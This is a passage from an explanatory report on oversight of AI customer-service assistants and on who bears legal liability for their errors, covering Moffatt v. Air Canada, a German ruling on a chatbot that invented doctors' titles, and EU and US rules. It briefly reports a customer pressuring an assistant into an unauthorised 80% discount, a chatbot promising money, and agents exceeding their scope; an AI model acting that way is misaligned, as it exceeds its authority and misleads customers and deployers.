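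Cuadron and colleagues added a safeguard just before the assistant changes a record. A second model restates the relevant rules to the assistant and asks the customer to confirm. With this safeguard and some tidying of the conversation history, Qwen3-Thinking completed about 11% more of the shop tasks. The confirmations came from simulated customers, who are more cooperative than real ones.

Assistants sometimes correct their own mistakes, so stopping every run at the first one would waste effort. *When to Intervene?* (2026) marks where each error in a run begins and whether the assistant recovers without help. An assistant that opens the wrong order and then corrects itself needs no interruption, but if it is about to cancel that order, the monitoring software has to stop it first.

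## Who is legally responsible for an assistant's errors

Monitoring won't catch every wrong refund or false answer, and somebody has to bear the loss from the errors it misses. So far, courts have mostly made the deployer bear that loss, using ordinary, long-standing law on false statements. There are still few decisions, and most come from lower courts or could change on appeal.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

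The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, Canada. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced fares after a death in the immediate family, and its chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to a page with the actual rule, which did not allow applications after travel.

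Moffatt also phoned the airline and learned that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and a return ticket for C$845.38, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023, after a long email exchange, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link.

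Moffatt had no lawyer and didn't name a legal claim. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

- The company owed the customer a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- The customer reasonably relied on the statement.
- Relying on it caused the customer a loss.

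Rivers found a duty of care because Air Canada was selling a service to Moffatt. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

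Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one part of a company's website against another. The airline's last defence relied on contract terms that it described but didn't submit, so Rivers rejected that too.

The tribunal compared what Moffatt had paid with the cost of two C$380 fares plus taxes and charges. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, a total of C$812.02. The fares, taxes and charges listed in the decision give damages of C$670.88, so the tribunal seems to have made two C$10 errors and awarded Moffatt C$20 too little.

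The decision binds no other court. It also rests on little evidence, because Air Canada explained nothing about how its chatbot worked. Rivers found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care but didn't say how much care would have been enough, so other deployers can't learn from the case how much testing they need. A company that could show careful testing might do better.

Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as a small step from earlier cases about companies' pre-programmed tools. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* expresses doubt that small-claims courts will resolve the law on AI and corporate liability, and quotes Sookman wondering whether Air Canada would have done better to settle the case. Companies that settle avoid publicity, which may be one reason there are so few rulings.

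### Later rulings

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany ruled against Aesthetify, a beauty treatment company whose managing directors are physicians known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The company's chatbot had said that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a qualification neither has. It then gave them two other specialist titles that don't exist. The judgment is on the website of Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued. According to the judgment, the company's own web pages never made these claims. The chatbot therefore probably made them up.

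Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers weren't the company's conduct. The judges disagreed, because the company controlled how the chatbot communicated. After the association's warning letter, the company had added an instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist", and the false answers stopped. The judges thought patients were bound to ask about qualifications, so the company should have made sure those answers were correct before launch. They did not accept as an excuse that an outside contractor had built the chatbot.

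The court prohibited the false titles, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and ordered the company to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning letter. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The judgment wasn't final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a possible trend towards strict liability in practice, under which companies would be liable for false statements on their websites however careful they had been. The German case fits this trend better than the Canadian one, because the judges in Hamm treated the assistant's answers as the company's own acts and discussed its carelessness only as a fallback, whereas Moffatt had to show negligence. DLA Piper had found no similar US decision by June 2026.

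A Munich court has taken a similar view of AI summaries in Google's search results. It treated them as Google's own content (Gesetze Bayern, 2026), so Google couldn't use the legal protection for search engines that merely list other people's pages. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome the ruling and note that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers for themselves.

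By contrast, a Chinese court did not hold the developer of a general-purpose chatbot liable for its error. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that a user named Liang asked about a university and got the wrong location for its main campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that an AI can't make a legally binding promise, and that the developer had met its obligations with a user agreement and warnings about errors.

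These cases probably differ more because of who was speaking and on what subject than because of the country. Air Canada and Aesthetify were giving information about their own fares and staff, which they could easily check, whereas the Chinese developer couldn't check every fact about every university. A deployer would be unwise to expect the leniency the Chinese developer received if its assistant gives a false answer about its own refund policy.

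### A discount the company never meant to offer

A customer who persuaded a UK company's assistant to offer 80% off wanted the company to honour that price. This raises different legal questions from Moffatt's claim, which sought to recover a loss.

There may have been no contract. On many websites, an order is only the customer's offer to buy, and the company accepts it by confirming the order or sending the goods. The owner cancelled this order, but taking a deposit first might have counted as acceptance.

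If there was a contract, the customer could argue apparent authority. Under this doctrine, a company can be bound by a deal its agent had no permission to make if the company's own conduct made it look as though the agent had permission. A chatbot isn't a legal person, so a court would have to extend the doctrine to software or reach the same result in another way. Hinojosa argues that a company's branding and the chatbot's official role could create the appearance of authority.

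The company could reply that the discount was a mistake. In many legal systems, customers can't enforce a price they knew was an error. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall* (2004), a Singapore court refused to enforce online orders for more than 1,600 laser printers at S$66 each, because the buyers knew the real price was far higher.

The table compares the 80% discount with a more ordinary case, in which an assistant offers a customer a code for 10% off without prompting and the checkout accepts it. The outcomes are estimates because no court has ruled on either case.

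| Legal argument | What matters | 80% after an hour of pressure | Unprompted 10% code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent authority | Did the company make it look as though the assistant could agree to this? | Weak | Strong |
| Mistake (the company's defence) | Did the customer know that the offer was an error? | Strong defence | Weak defence |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Did the customer lose money by reasonably relying on the offer? | Weak, because the owner refunded the deposit | Possible if the company later charges full price |
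| Misleading conduct | Would the offer mislead an ordinary consumer? | Doubtful | Likely if the company doesn't honour it |

Laws against misleading conduct protect consumers without requiring them to prove that a company broke a promise. The Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct in business even when the company didn't intend to mislead anyone. Aesthetify lost under Germany's law on misleading conduct. The judges in Hamm left open whether a company is also responsible for answers that a user provokes with leading questions, so their ruling wouldn't necessarily help the customer who spent an hour asking for a bigger discount.

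### When a message to the assistant starts a legal process

An assistant can also cause legal trouble by mishandling what a customer tells it. A legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' articles, gives examples such as "I dispute this transaction" and "I revoke authorization". If the assistant replies politely but doesn't pass the message on, the company may miss a legal deadline, even if the assistant said nothing false.

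Under Regulation E, the US payments rule that CXBENCH tested, a customer can report an error orally or in writing. A report that identifies the customer, the account and the suspected error starts the bank's duty to investigate. The bank can ask for written confirmation within ten business days, but it can't disregard the original report.

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, is stricter about the form a dispute takes. A billing dispute generally has to be in writing and reach the lender's designated address within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error. A message to a chatbot may not qualify. But if the chatbot answers that it has opened a dispute, the customer has no reason to write to the right address, and the 60 days may run out. The customer might then have a claim over the false answer even though the dispute was invalid.

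Whether a chat message counts as notice depends on its wording and the bank's procedures. A bank can avoid arguments over this by having its software forward every message that might be a dispute to the staff who handle disputes.

### Why a disclaimer may not protect the deployer

A notice such as "answers may contain errors" could make it less reasonable for a customer to rely on an answer. The Mondaq analysis treats such a notice as one fact among several. The notice will probably count for less if the assistant works inside the customer's account, addresses the customer by name and states a payment deadline without qualification, and if the customer can't easily reach a person.

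The company Aesthetify argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and check the answers. The judges found no evidence for this and thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's. They also said the company was unlikely to have used a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it. Experiments partly support the judges, since people often follow an assistant's wrong advice even after a warning.

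A disclaimer may also be invalid as a contract term. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a trader tells a consumer about a service can become part of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy. The trader can qualify the information at the time but can't simply exclude responsibility for it in the small print. No reported case seems to have applied this rule to a chatbot. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) predicts that an English court would decide a case like Moffatt's in much the same way, but its open questions include the effect of disclaimers and how often a company should test its chatbot.

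A note beside a risky answer, such as one about sale items, should give the company more legal protection than a general warning, because it is some evidence that the company took care.

### Dividing the loss between deployer, supplier and developer

The customer usually has a contract only with the deployer and will claim against the deployer. The deployer can then try to recover what it pays from the supplier that built the assistant, but supplier contracts often limit the supplier's liability, for example to one year's fees. Model developers' standard terms usually make business customers responsible for checking the output.

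Suppose an airline pays a supplier $60,000 a year for an assistant, and the assistant gives thousands of passengers a wrong cancellation rule, costing the airline $400,000 in compensation. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, the airline can recover at most $60,000 from the supplier. An insurance policy with a $100,000 deductible might cover $240,000, leaving the airline to pay the remaining $100,000. This is why a deployer should read the liability clause before it buys. To recover even the $60,000, the airline must prove that the supplier broke the contract. If the airline itself uploaded an outdated policy, the supplier will probably owe nothing.

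Insurance for this kind of loss is fairly new. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes a product sold at Lloyd's of London since May 2025 through the startup Armilla. It covers court claims against a business by people harmed by an underperforming AI product. The policy's definition of "underperforming" matters to a deployer, because an assistant that makes as many mistakes as expected might not qualify. Single claims as small as Moffatt's will usually fall below the deductible.

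Legislators have started to limit how far companies can shift the blame. California's AB 316 applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system. According to DLA Piper, defendants can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault. A company can therefore still try to blame its supplier.

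The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people harmed by a defective product claim from the manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so a patient injured by a defective medical AI assistant might be able to use it. It doesn't cover purely financial losses like Moffatt's.

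When an assistant advises a professional, the professional usually remains responsible for the decision. Judges have fined lawyers for citing invented cases, whatever software the lawyers used. A misdiagnosed patient would normally sue the physician or hospital, and the court would ask whether the physician took reasonable care.

### Rules on disclosure and human oversight

Liability applies after something has gone wrong. Other rules tell companies what to do beforehand, and the EU has the most detailed ones.

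Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A company that puts its own brand on a chatbot can count as the provider, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out, so the duty doesn't fall only on model developers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*. The European Commission's guidelines on the article aren't binding but are meant to shape enforcement, as Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* explains.

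Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply to many systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit checks, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

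Most customer-service assistants aren't high-risk, so Article 14 won't apply to the ones that handle refunds. It may also not apply to some important decisions. The high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but denying a claim is a different activity, so a private insurer might argue that the list doesn't cover an assistant that denies claims.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, could fill some of that gap. Article 22 restricts decisions made solely by software when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Companies can still automate such decisions if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. Where they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person ask for human review and contest the result. Denying an $8,000 insurance claim would probably qualify as a significant effect, but refusing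 to refund a $54 bottle probably wouldn't. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Article 22 might therefore still apply to an insurer whose employees approve whatever the assistant recommends.

The table shows these and other rules that bear on assistants and access to a person.

| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
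|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Binding since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Human oversight of high-risk systems | Law, but not applicable until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human review of significant automated decisions | Binding since 2018 |
| EU Directive 2023/2673 | Access to a person before signing a financial contract online | Binding through national laws since June 2026 |
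| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Allows more automated decisions than the GDPR, with a right to human review | Binding |
| Australian Consumer Law | Misleading or deceptive conduct | Binding |
| Australian Privacy Act, new duty | Disclosing significant automated decisions in privacy policies | Binding from 10 December 2026 |
| California AB 316 | No defence that the AI acted autonomously | Binding |
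| CFPB, *Chatbots in consumer finance* | Wrong answers, missed disputes and poor access to staff | Advisory |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | Hallucinations, and AI agents that exceed their intended scope | Advisory |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act (US) | Disclosing AI and transferring customers to a person on request | A Senate bill from 2025 |

FINRA oversees US brokerage firms under powers delegated by law. PYMNTS reports that FINRA warned firms to develop procedures for AI agents that act beyond what the user intended. The warning is advice, but FINRA's ordinary supervision rules are binding, and a firm that ignored the warning would find it harder to defend its supervision.

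Few of these rules give an ordinary customer a right to speak to a person. The EU directive gives that right only for financial services, and the rules on automated decisions apply only after a significant decision. In the UK, the financial regulator's Consumer Duty requires banks and insurers to give customers support that meets their needs, but doesn't require a person to handle every query. A customer who can't reach a person through a shop's chatbot may have no specific rule to rely on in any of these places.

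### Whether small losses lead to claims

Moffatt spent 15 months pursuing a few hundred dollars. Most people wouldn't, so a company can do a lot of harm through many small losses and pay for very little of it.

Suppose an assistant states a wrong rule that costs 1,000 customers $50 each, and 20 of them claim and win. The error causes $50,000 in losses, but the company pays only $1,000 in compensation. Spending $10,000 on a check that would have prevented the error would save money overall, but not for a company that considers only its liability. To give the company the right incentive, a court would have to award each successful claimant $2,500, or 50 times the loss. Courts rarely do that for a careless statement.

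Liability can also deter companies from using assistants that do more good than harm. Suppose another assistant handles 100,000 conversations, saving the company $40,000 in staff time and customers waiting time worth $100,000. It also gives 1,000 wrong answers that cost customers $50 each. The benefits total $140,000 and the harm $50,000, so the assistant is useful overall. But if the company has to pay for all of the harm and can't charge customers for the time they save, it loses $10,000 and may shut the assistant down. In practice, the company would more likely keep the assistant for parcel tracking and send questions where errors are expensive to staff, which might be better for everyone.

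*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that postponing these requirements only delays the problem. This objection applies less to a shop's chatbot, which mainly has to tell people that it is an AI.

In ordinary customer service, liability currently seems more likely to deter companies too little than too much, because many customers never notice an error and others give up. Schneier and Sanders' argument for holding companies accountable is therefore persuasive, but it depends on someone bringing a case.

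Consumer associations can help because they can sue without a customer who has lost a lot of money. The association that sued Aesthetify didn't have to show that a patient had lost any, and the threat of a €250,000 fine matters much more to a company than an award of C$812. Ombudsman schemes also make small complaints practical. In the UK, a bank customer who gets no satisfactory answer within eight weeks can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. One complaint came from a Santander customer who couldn't get a credit card number from the bank's chatbot, then gave up on its automated phone line after about three and a half minutes.

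AI is also making it cheaper to bring a claim. Garfield AI, a British law firm that runs on AI, handles claims of up to £10,000 and charges £2 for a letter before action and £50 for a claim form. Sud.ua's *AI Wins a Court Case for the First Time* reports that the firm helped a freelancer win £7,000 in unpaid fees, although a barrister represented her at the hearing. *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant* (Rose, 2026) describes an Oxford doctoral student with no legal training who used AI to win a claim against the energy company SSE over a defunct meter. People who lose cases are less likely to make the news, so these stories don't show how often such claims succeed. Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* advises people to learn their rights from reliable sources before they have a chatbot draft a complaint.

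Making claims cheaper to bring helps only customers who know they have one. A rule requiring deployers to search their logs for everyone affected by an error, and to repay them, would also compensate customers who never file a claim.
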